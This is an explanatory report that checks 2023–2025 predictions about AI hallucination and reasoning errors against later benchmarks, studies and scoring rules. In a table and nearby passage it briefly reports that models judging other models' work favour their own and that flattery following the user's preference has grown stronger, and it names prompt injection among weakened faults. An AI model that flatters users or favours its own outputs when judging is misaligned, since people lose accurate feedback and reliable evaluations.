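| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

None of these models passes. Claude 4.5 Haiku comes closest, but it answered only about one question in six correctly. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest net score despite its high hallucination rate, because it answered many more questions correctly than the others. Only four of the 40 models gave more correct answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

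Bettors on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, were sceptical of a stronger version of the claim. Late in 2025, they put the odds of a yes on *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* at 8%. The market's creator planned to decide the outcome personally, so the odds also reflected guesses about how the creator would judge it.

At least one leading model seems to have met the threshold by June 2026. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a programmer's blog post, lists a hallucination rate of 48% for Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis later showed an accuracy of 65% for that model. If both figures describe the same settings, Fable 5 answered about 17% of all questions wrongly (48% of the 35% it did not answer correctly), and it met the threshold no more than six months after the end of 2025.

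Its successor, Fable 5.1, was slightly more accurate, at 67%, but its net score was 43, so it answered about 24% of questions wrongly and was over the limit again. GPT-6 Astra was just under the limit in September, at about 19%. Its hallucination rate was far below the 92% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found no loss of accuracy.

### Everyday prompts and summaries

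Models make fewer errors on ordinary requests. In OpenAI's tests with prompts that imitate ChatGPT use, fewer than one in ten answers from the GPT-5 models contained a major error. OpenAI released these models before the end of 2025, so on this measure the prediction easily came true by the later deadline. The test can't be used to judge the earlier deadline because its published results begin with GPT-5.

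A third kind of test gives the model the facts and checks whether it sticks to them. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs a leaderboard of this kind in three steps:

1. The model receives the text of an article and an instruction to summarise it.
2. A detection program compares the summary with the article and gives a score between 0 and 1. Any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
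3. Vectara calculates the share of summaries that contain one.

This test counts only faithfulness errors, which are statements the article doesn't support. A summary passes if it copies the wrong year for a battle from the article, but may fail if the model corrects the year from memory.

CodingFleet, a software vendor, reproduced part of the leaderboard as it stood in May 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model that had narrowly failed on AA-Omniscience, had a hallucination rate of 9.8%, compared with 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% for the much larger Claude Opus 4.7. These rates aren't directly comparable with those on Vectara's first leaderboard, which used easier articles.

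The detection program can also make mistakes, which matter more as real errors become rarer. Suppose 2% of a model's summaries contain a hallucination, and the program catches all of them but also flags 8% of the faithful summaries. The reported rate would be 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.08, or about 9.8%, nearly five times the true figure. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper by Tamber, Bao and colleagues on Vectara's work, acknowledges limitations in current detection methods and reports that models still frequently contradict the text they are given or add things it doesn't support.

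Published hallucination rates for the same model can differ widely within days. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's stated rate had changed from 4.2% to 2% within a few hours. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%, so Astra's advantage grew from about threefold to nearly fivefold. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of performance. Artificial Analysis's figure for Astra that month was 51%. Without relying on a false number, a reader could have concluded that Astra was well within Suleyman's limit or far outside it.

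### Dario Amodei, 2025: fewer hallucinations than people

Suleyman's prediction, as Marcus reported it, set an absolute limit on errors. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, instead compared models with people. According to Gülen (2025), in *AI might be hallucinating less than humans do*, he did so at a press briefing during Anthropic's first developer event, in San Francisco. Amodei said it "really depends how you measure it", but suspected that models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though "in more surprising ways" (*Anthropic CEO claims AI models hallucinate less than humans*, the Lifeboat Foundation's repost of a TechCrunch report).

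Amodei was arguing that hallucination doesn't prevent AI from reaching human-level intelligence or better. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports that he repeated the claim at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, and summarises it as applying at least to "well-defined factual settings".

The remark can't be checked as worded. It describes the present, so it has no deadline, and "depends how you measure it" doesn't specify a measure. AA-Omniscience and Vectara's leaderboard both rank models against other models. Novyny.LIVE's *Anthropic stated that AI models "hallucinate" less than humans* notes that the claim is difficult to confirm.

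Comparing a model with people makes sense when a person is the alternative. A company choosing between a model and a clerk to answer customers' questions should want to know which is wrong less often, even if both are wrong fairly often. The comparison is less useful when the alternative is a database or an encyclopaedia, because a model that is right more often than the average adult could still be a poor place to look up the dose of a medicine.

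### What human baseline would test it

The result would depend on which people were chosen. According to Artificial Analysis, experts with doctorates reach 65% accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, while skilled non-experts reach 34% even with web access. A model that scored 50% would do better than the non-experts but worse than the experts. GPQA is also a multiple-choice test scored on accuracy, so it doesn't show how often people would rather have said "I don't know".

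The denominator can change the winner as well. Imagine a well-read person who takes AA-Omniscience under the same instructions as the models. Out of 100 questions, this person answers 10 correctly and 10 wrongly, and leaves 80 blank. Claude Fable 5.2's actual results provide a comparison:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Imagined person | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 10% | 12% |
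| questions not answered correctly | 11% | about 57% |
| answers graded correct or incorrect | 50% | 13% |

The person hallucinates less by the first two measures and far more by the third. Anyone betting on Amodei's claim would need to choose one of these measures in advance.

A fair trial would give people and models the same questions, the same access to the web and the same penalty for wrong answers. The graders should not know which answers came from people. Since nobody is an expert in 42 topics, each participant should answer questions from one field. If 100 specialists answered 30 questions each, their 3,000 answers would be enough to measure an error rate of 12% to within about 1.2 percentage points. That margin assumes independent errors, and it would be wider if some participants guessed much more than others.

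Such a trial would still cover only short questions with one right answer. To learn about ordinary work, researchers could take real queries from a company's helpline, collect replies from staff and from models, and count the replies that contain a serious error. Measuring errors per claim instead would favour whoever pads replies with easy, true statements.

The trial should also test the second half of Amodei's remark, because an error that looks odd to an expert may not look odd to a customer. Researchers could ask a separate group of readers to mark anything they doubt in the replies. If staff got 10% of replies wrong and readers caught 80% of those, readers would accept false information in 2% of the staff's replies. If a model got 6% wrong and readers caught 40% of those, they would accept false information in 3.6% of the model's replies. The model would then mislead readers nearly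 twice as often, even though it hallucinated less, as Amodei suspected.

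## Bill Gates, 2023: errors in reasoning and mathematics fixed within two years

Three months before Altman and Suleyman spoke about hallucination, Bill Gates made a forecast that also covered mathematics. Gates co-founded Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was building its models into Office. By 2023 he worked full-time in philanthropy, but he had been meeting OpenAI's team since 2016. In mid-2022 he challenged them to train a model that could pass an Advanced Placement biology exam, a college-level test for American secondary-school students, and expected it to take two or three years. OpenAI did it in a few months, with a model that got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right.

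Gates, in *The Age of AI has Begun*, told this story and then listed what chatbots still did badly:

- They could misread what a request was for, and so fail to see whether the user wanted fiction or fact.
- Their practical advice could contain invented details, such as hotels that don't exist.
- They got mathematics problems wrong "because they struggle with abstract reasoning".

Gates wrote that none of these was a fundamental limitation and that developers would probably have them "largely fixed in less than two years", perhaps a good deal sooner. He expected faster progress than after the microprocessor arrived, because the software industry had been tiny then, whereas a huge global industry was now turning to AI. That is a reason to expect rapid progress in general, but it doesn't explain why these three faults would be among those that developers fixed.

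The essay appeared on 21 March 2023, and Prakash (2023) reported on it the same day in *Bill Gates says the ‘age of A.I. has begun’*. Fortune (2023) described the forecast as covering areas where AI struggles to compete with humans, such as abstract reasoning. That description is broader than Gates's own list. In the card below, which uses Gates's list, "largely fixed" means at least 80% fewer errors.

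| Entry | Misread requests | Invented details in advice | Wrong mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and stake | Co-founder of Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI | Same | Same |
| Exact words | "largely fixed in less than two years" | Same | Same |
| Date | 21 March 2023 | Same | Same |
| Deadline | 21 March 2025 | Same | Same |
| Resolution criterion | 80% fewer misread requests | 80% fewer invented items, judged mainly by academic references | 80% fewer wrong answers to the same problems |
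| Reason offered | Much of the software industry is turning to AI | Same | Same |
| Verdict at the deadline | Not checkable | Not met | Met |
| Verdict in December 2026 | Not checkable | Partly met | Met |

Near the end of the essay, Gates also wrote that whatever limitations AI had would "be gone before we know it". Nobody can check this prediction because it includes no date or measure.

### Mathematics

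The largest improvement before the deadline came from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI tested its models on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing hardly helps. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 12%. The first full reasoning model, o1, solved 74% in results published in September 2024, and o3-mini solved 87% at its highest setting in January 2025. By then, two months before Gates's deadline, the share of wrong answers had fallen from 88% to 13%, a reduction of 85%.

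These problems are harder than most of what people ask a chatbot, so this is fairly strong evidence that the prediction came true. But GPT-4o was still ChatGPT's default model in March 2025, and users who didn't switch to a reasoning model missed much of the improvement.

AI then advanced much further in mathematics than Gates had forecast, which fits the writer Benjamin Todd's finding that most AI forecasters expected too little. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-assisted result on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge released a version that also covers the generalised hypothesis. Kelly and colleagues mention both the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results as examples of AI's progress. Both come with formal proofs that a computer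 can check line by line.

A system that fails 999 times and succeeds once can still prove a theorem if a proof checker rejects the failures. The proofs therefore show great capability but are little evidence of how often a model is wrong when nobody checks its answers, which is the kind of error Gates was writing about. Two studies from November 2026 provide better evidence on such errors. One reran old tests of known weaknesses on newer models, and the other asked easy questions many times.

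### How long a published weakness lasts

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models. The two Stanford researchers used 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they did the following:

1. They ran the same test on every model.
2. They expressed each result as a relative effect size, e. A value of 1 means that the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means that it has disappeared.
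3. They fitted a trend line of e against the models' release dates.
4. They read off the value of the line at 30 September 2026 and called the finding expired if it was 0.2 or less.

Suppose a 2023 paper found that models got 40% of one type of question wrong. If the trend line has since fallen to 6%, e is 0.15 and the finding has expired. If it has fallen to 20%, e is 0.5 and the finding has only weakened. Expiry requires an 80% reduction, as "largely fixed" does on the card. The verdict depends on the trend, so a finding can expire even if one or two models still show a strong effect.

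| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, errors in arithmetic in other bases, missing facts in the middle of a long text, inventing references |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Failing questions that combine two facts, inventing names of software packages, obeying hidden instructions (prompt injection) |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
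| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Models that judge other models' work favouring their own, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

Most of the expired findings described tasks that models simply couldn't do. Five of the nine findings about reasoning expired, which supports Gates's prediction about reasoning. Some limits that come from how models store knowledge have weakened but not disappeared. One is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned that Anna is Ben's mother can't name Anna's child.

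The faults that remain are mostly in tasks without a clear right answer. This is probably because developers can automatically check whether a model has counted the letters in a word correctly, and reward it in training when it has, but can't as easily check whether its praise for a poem is sincere. People also tend to like praise, so training on their ratings can make flattery worse. There has still been some progress on these faults, and models now rarely abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it.

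The 44% probably overstates how quickly weaknesses in general disappear. Findings often become widely cited because the original effect was striking, and striking effects tend to be smaller when someone repeats the test. Developers also hear about famous failures and can train against them. Obscure weaknesses don't shrink for either of these reasons.

Still, most of the study's 50 findings had weakened or expired within 15 months of publication, so relying on old evidence can mislead. *When Technology Outruns Science*, a 2026 survey of studies that compare language models, found that the median model was 474 days old, or almost 16 months, at publication. For studies published in 2025, the median was 557 days. Someone checking Gates's forecast against a typical new study in March 2025 would have been reading about a model from September 2023.

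In April 2026, a paper in PLOS One reported that doctoral students outperform generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. The AI tested was GPT-4o, which was almost two years old by then (Turner, 2026, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*).

### Invented references and invented hotels

Nobody seems to have tracked how often chatbots recommend hotels that don't exist. Academic references are a reasonable substitute, because a model can also invent their names and details, and a reader can check them.

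In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT produce brief literature reviews and checked whether the cited works existed. With GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, 55% of the references were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found that these models rarely invented references, though some other models still invent them. Turner reads their results as showing that the best current models have a rate of invented references at or near zero.

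Progress was less complete around the deadline. In a study described in Nature, GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental-health disorders. Nearly 20% of its 176 references were fabricated, and 45% of the others contained errors, often a wrong or invented DOI (the code that identifies a publication online). About 44% of the references were therefore both real and free of errors (0.80 × 0.55). The 20% fabrication rate is about 64% lower than the 55% in the earlier study, which misses the 80% criterion. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts, but the problem is hard to describe as largely fixed when about one reference in five is fake.

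The card's verdict is "partly met" because by late 2026 the leading models meet the criterion for references but don't clearly meet it for every kind of invented detail. Queen and Zou class made-up software packages and hallucinations in niche subjects as weakened rather than expired. A small hotel in a remote town may have more in common with a niche subject than with a well-known journal article.

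The references also cast doubt on Gates's diagnosis that a model invents hotels because it can't tell whether the user wants real ones. Altman offered a similar explanation in Delhi. Models often invent things when they understand the request but lack the facts. A user who asks for a literature review clearly wants real references, yet GPT-4o made up almost a fifth of them. DeepSeek-V3 likewise gave wrong birthdays even though the prompt told it to respond only if it knew.

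Invented references have also reached the scientific literature in large numbers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 alone were hallucinated. Moderators of preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them. People wrote these papers with models from 2025 or earlier, so the estimate does not rule out a rate near zero in the newest models. But it shows how much false material can enter the scientific record before a fault is fixed, and later models may learn from that material.

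### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Passing an old test once does not show how consistently a model performs. On 24 November 2026, Kelly (2026) announced a Google test of this in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. The test contains 544 prompts that most people can solve in about a minute. One shows several coffee mugs, and the model must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

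Each of the 136 prompt families has an original and three variants that change names, order or layout without making the task harder. Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times on each of 18 models, without tools. They then calculated the probability that four of the six runs, chosen at random, would all be correct. If a model gets five of the six right, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four exclude the failed run, so its score on that prompt is one third. They multiplied the scores of the four prompts to get the probability of 16 correct runs in the family.

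The table below shows the five best models. Its last two columns are what the scores would be if errors were independent.

| Model | One try | All 16 runs | If all 16 runs were independent | If only the four prompts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% | 84% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% | 81% |
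| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% | 77% |
| Average | 96.9% | 85.8% | 60% | 83% |

The fourth column raises the single-try score to the 16th power, which assumes that every run has the same risk of failure. The models' real scores are far higher, because their errors are concentrated on a few prompts that they fail repeatedly. The fifth column accounts for this by raising the probability of four correct runs on an average prompt to the fourth power, and the result is close to the real scores.

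Failing one prompt is a poor predictor of whether a model will fail the other three in the same family. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The 18 models together failed it in 78 of 108 runs but had only 11 failures on the other three prompts combined. A company that tests a model on one version of a task can't assume the model will handle a nearly identical version.

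Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the underlying capability, because they solve at least one run in almost every family. This standard is very lenient, since one success in 16 runs is enough. GPT-6.2 Astra's probability of at least one success in four tries at a prompt is 97.9%, hardly above its single-try score, so there are about 11 prompts that it almost never solves. If those 11 are in different families, they affect 8% of the 136 families, which accounts for nearly all of its shortfall. Astra is very consistent from run to run, but it lacks the ability to solve a few prompts that look as easy as the rest. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from prompts that a model never solved and half from prompts that it solved only some of the time.

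The mathematics results are better than the overall scores. On the prompts about arithmetic, sorting and following symbolic rules, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% for all 16 runs and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5%. But Carbon's score dropped to 55.1% at low reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, reached only 30% at its highest setting. The fix Gates predicted is real, but it depends on using a strong model and giving it time to reason.

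Vision is the main remaining problem. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often by misjudging position or direction or miscounting objects. More reasoning hardly helped with these errors. Carbon's higher reasoning setting raised its score on the vision prompts by only about three points. Gates's essay doesn't list reading images among the weaknesses, so these failures don't count against his forecast.

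A smaller group of errors, 8% of the wrong answers, is closer to his complaint about misread requests. In these, the model gave the standard solution to a well-known puzzle although the prompt had changed a key condition, or it answered as if a false premise were true. So models still sometimes answer a different question from the one asked. The first part of the forecast can't be checked, however, because the test included no model from 2023 for comparison.

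The scores also make the models look less reliable than they are in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model in a panel of five, later seven, had failed it at least once. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so no prompt was chosen because one of those models had failed it, but newer models can have the same weaknesses as older ones.

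People make mistakes on these questions too. Four people tried each original prompt with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and the average person got 90.8% right, less than any of the five best models on one try. That figure overstates people's accuracy, because the researchers had dropped every prompt that fewer than three of the four solved. The average before that was 80.3%. Nobody asked the same person to solve a family 16 times. If people's errors were independent, someone who is right 90.8% of the time would get all 16 right only 21% of the time, but the models' results show that assuming independence can make the estimate far too low.

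The models also did best on logic and arithmetic and worst on images, the reverse of people. Human checks are therefore likely to help businesses that use these models most when the model has to read an image, and least on the kind of mathematics that Gates expected developers to fix.

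## Solvable within a year, or never: Raza Habib and the sceptics

Raza Habib gave both a date for solving hallucination and a mechanism. Altman, Suleyman and Gates gave dates but said little about how developers would remove errors by then. Habib has a doctorate in machine learning and co-founded Humanloop, a London start-up that worked on more efficient ways to train language models. On 16 April 2024 he told a Fortune conference that he was optimistic about solving hallucination. Pressed on how long it would take, he answered, "Within a year."

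Habib's reasoning rests on the order in which developers train a model. They first pretrain it on a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it, and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds more likely. Habib said that models are "surprisingly well calibrated" before this last stage, and that developers then "undo this". He argued that since the knowledge is "kind of there already", they only need a way to preserve it.

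Others had already concluded the opposite from how language models work. Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington, told O'Brien in August 2023, "This isn't fixable." She said that language models only ever make things up, so when their text is correct, "that is by chance". She added that developers might tune them to be right more often, but the remaining failures would probably be obscure ones that readers would struggle to notice. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, made a milder claim in the same article. She said that models are designed to predict the next word, so there will be "some rate at which the model does that inaccurately", but she gave no figure or date.

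Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the sceptical case as a formula in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture (LeCun, 2024). He called these models "doomed" because errors build up as an answer gets longer, and described the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was promoting such a redesign, a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions.

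### Calibration before and after human feedback

The best-known evidence for Habib's claim is a pair of charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The charts group the model's answers to multiple-choice questions by the probability it gave them, and show what share of each group was right. Confidence and accuracy matched closely before reinforcement learning but not afterwards.

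Pretraining produces calibration because of how it scores predictions. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. If a model answers many two-option questions with 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, its average penalty is −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1, or about 0.76. Lowering its confidence to 70% would reduce the penalty to 0.61, so training pushes its confidence toward 70%.

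Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers pushes the other way. If one of two options is right 70% of the time, a model that picks it 70% of the time is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, while one that always picks it is right in 70%. Training therefore drives the model's probability for that option towards 100%, although the model has no new information about which option is right. In a talk on his work with Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala also blamed training that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

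Habib's diagnosis therefore fits GPT-4, but the charts are weak evidence that a fix was near. They cover multiple-choice questions, so the model never had to supply a fact itself. Calibration also doesn't prevent false answers by itself. A perfectly calibrated model with no information about a stranger's birthday would give each date a probability of about 1/365. If it names a date anyway, it will be wrong about 364 times out of 365. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, made a mathematical version of this point five months before Habib spoke.

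Later evidence is mixed on whether models stay calibrated through the full course of training. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had noticeably improved in recent models. But Kalai and colleagues report that around mid-2025, most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. They add that calibration error is a poor measure of hallucination, since a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

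The GPT-4 charts also count against part of Bender's argument. If models were right only by chance, their confidence would not predict which answers were correct. Bender may have meant only that nothing in the basic procedure checks a statement against the world. That is true, but we can't infer from it how often the statements will be wrong.

### Errors that compound with length

LeCun's formula treats each token as a step in a many-step task. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and no later token can bring it back, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At e = 0.1%, half of all answers have gone wrong by about 700 tokens, and a 2,000-token answer is right 14% of the time. For 90% of 2,000-token answers to be right, the model could make only about one error in 19,000 tokens.

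Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but notes that it assumes errors occur at a constant rate, are independent, and cannot be recovered from.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risk of error varies between tokens, and that most carry little risk because grammar and the preceding text nearly determine them. It cites a study in which only about 9% of tokens depended strongly on distant context. If those tokens have an error rate of 1% and the rest have none, a 1,000-token answer is right 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token has a 1% error rate. But if the risky share stays at 9%, accuracy still falls exponentially, though more slowly, to about 0.01% at 10,000 tokens. The decline is slower than exponential only if the number of risky tokens grows more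 slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues expect that it does, but they have not fitted their model to data.

The error rate can also rise during a task, so reliability can fall faster than LeCun's formula implies. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half its runs. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more new errors.

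Models that reasoned before answering did not have this weakness. GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, while DeepSeek-V3, without written reasoning, failed to complete four. GPT-5 still generates one token at a time, so this improvement did not require the redesign that LeCun called for.

Sinha and colleagues also use the formula to calculate how long a task can be before a model's chance of finishing it without error falls to half. With a constant accuracy p per step, that length is ln 0.5 / ln p. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases it from 69 steps to 693. A gain that looks tiny on a single-step test can therefore make a model useful for tasks ten times as long.

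LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). *The Deterministic Horizon* found that errors in written reasoning cluster. At the same average error rate, clustered errors leave more answers free of errors than independent ones would.

The most important assumption in LeCun's formula is that errors can't be corrected. A reply in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model reasoning step by step can write down a wrong answer and then correct it. The probability of error then rises and falls again as the text gets longer, which the formula doesn't allow.

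Miranda proposes an alternative in which a run is either on track or off track, with some chance of recovery at each step. If the chance of going wrong is 1% and the chance of recovering is 10%, the share of runs on track settles at 0.10 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 91%, however long they continue. Miranda presents this as a hypothesis to test and reports no results.

Recovering from an error helps most when only the final answer counts. In a long report read from beginning to end, a false sentence on the first page does harm even if the tenth page is right. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, which fits such a report better than it fits a model's private reasoning. LeCun was right that longer answers offer more chances for error, which is why GPT-5.2's error rate was so much higher per answer than per claim.

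Developers can also correct errors from outside the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a task into single steps and has a model answer each step repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of the others. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and, in the worst case, all its wrong votes agree. The wrong answer then wins with probability 1 / (1 + 9ᵏ). With a lead of eight votes, that is about one in 43 million, so a million steps would all succeed about 98% of the time. A task a thousand times longer would need a lead of only 11 votes to succeed about 97% of the time. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) confirms that the system completed its million steps with no observed errors.

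Voting fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. Arbuzov and colleagues note that reasoning errors vary from one attempt to the next, while gaps in knowledge tend to produce the same wrong answer repeatedly. More votes can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues explain why pretrained models get such facts wrong. Their explanation doesn't depend on generating one token at a time, so it would apply equally to a model of a different design that learned to imitate text. They connect the problem to classification, which is the task of sorting items into categories:

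1. Mix true statements of the kind found in the training text with an equal number of random false ones.
2. Use the language model to sort them, by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold.
3. Measure the share that this method sorts wrongly.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model that writes statements must have an error rate of at least about twice this share. Suppose, for example, that the model has failed to learn 20% of the true statements, weighted by how often they occur, so they fall below the threshold. True statements make up half the mixture, so the model sorts at least 10% of the mixture wrongly. Because the model is calibrated, 20% of what it writes also comes from below the threshold, and nearly all of that is false because false statements vastly outnumber true ones there. The error rate is therefore about 20%, or twice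 10%.

This also makes Daniela Amodei's "some rate" more precise. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the rate depends on how many of them a model can learn from its training text. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this. If 20% of the birthday mentions in a large text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of further mentions would be for people whose birthdays the text didn't include. A model pretrained on that text should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

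The bound is looser for small collections. The formula's correction terms reduce 20% to about 18% for 100 million examples, but to about 8% for one million. The bound also doesn't explain every hallucination. Models have often invented references, even though books and articles usually appear many times in the training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a worse way to store titles than a database.

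### What the impossibility proofs rule out

The claim that hallucination is inevitable combines several different results. It is trivially true in one sense, because a model that gives every possible text a probability above zero will eventually produce a false one. But that probability could be so small that nobody would ever see it happen.

Other results are more substantial, but each has a condition. The classification bound applies to pretrained models that remain calibrated to their training text. Kalai and colleagues credit Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and Kalavasis and colleagues, with a second group of proofs, about models that generalise beyond their training examples. For broad classes of languages, such a model must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Computational limits also prevent any model from solving certain problems, such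 as breaking a strong code, in a reasonable time.

These proofs all rule out a model that answers every question correctly, but not one that declines some questions and is right whenever it answers. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that uses a database to answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, though few people would want it as an assistant. The proofs don't show how many questions a dependable model would have to leave unanswered.

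This complicates Habib's plan to preserve calibration. A model that outputs "I don't know" whenever it lacks a fact will produce that phrase far more often than it appears in the training text, so its output no longer matches that text. Kalai and colleagues write that models that don't hallucinate "should be poorly calibrated" in this sense. Developers need to preserve the model's ability to estimate how likely its own answer is to be right, then train it to withhold the answer when that likelihood is low.

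### Why tests reward guessing, and a scoring rule that doesn't

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, rates replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an honest "I don't know" could get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could get 5 or 6. Since developers choose between models partly by their scores, they tend to pick models that guess.

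The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and an abstention earns zero. For a model whose answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Expanding both sides and cancelling pt leaves p > t, so answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above the threshold.

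| Threshold t | Penalty | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The threshold should depend on how much harm an error would cause. A wrong guess at an acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. Stating the threshold also lets the same model guess more freely in a quiz than in a hospital. But real users rarely state one, so a model that does well on such tests must still infer the right threshold.

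In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on SimpleQA. They also tried a way to reduce hallucination in which a model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives results without a stated penalty. Its figures for wrong answers are the accuracy minus the published net scores.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
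|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and one-third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a company trying to lead an accuracy ranking would have had a reason not to use it. When the questions stated a one-point penalty, the check raised all four models' scores.

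Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better by answering nothing. In all but one case, they abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. This is direct evidence that the calibration problem Habib expected developers to solve by April 2025 remained in leading models released later that year.

In the same study, GPT-5-mini made fewer errors than the older o4-mini mostly by abstaining from questions it would otherwise have got wrong. With no scoring rule stated, GPT-5-mini got 21% of the questions wrong and o4-mini got 77% wrong. When the instructions told both to make their best guess, the figures were 77% and 79%, so GPT-5-mini could answer hardly any more of the questions correctly.

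### Training models to abstain

Tests influence models indirectly, through developers' choices. Researchers have also tried rewarding abstention during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Across several models and question sets, changing the size of that reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. A developer can choose the balance but still has to give up some correct answers to get fewer false ones.

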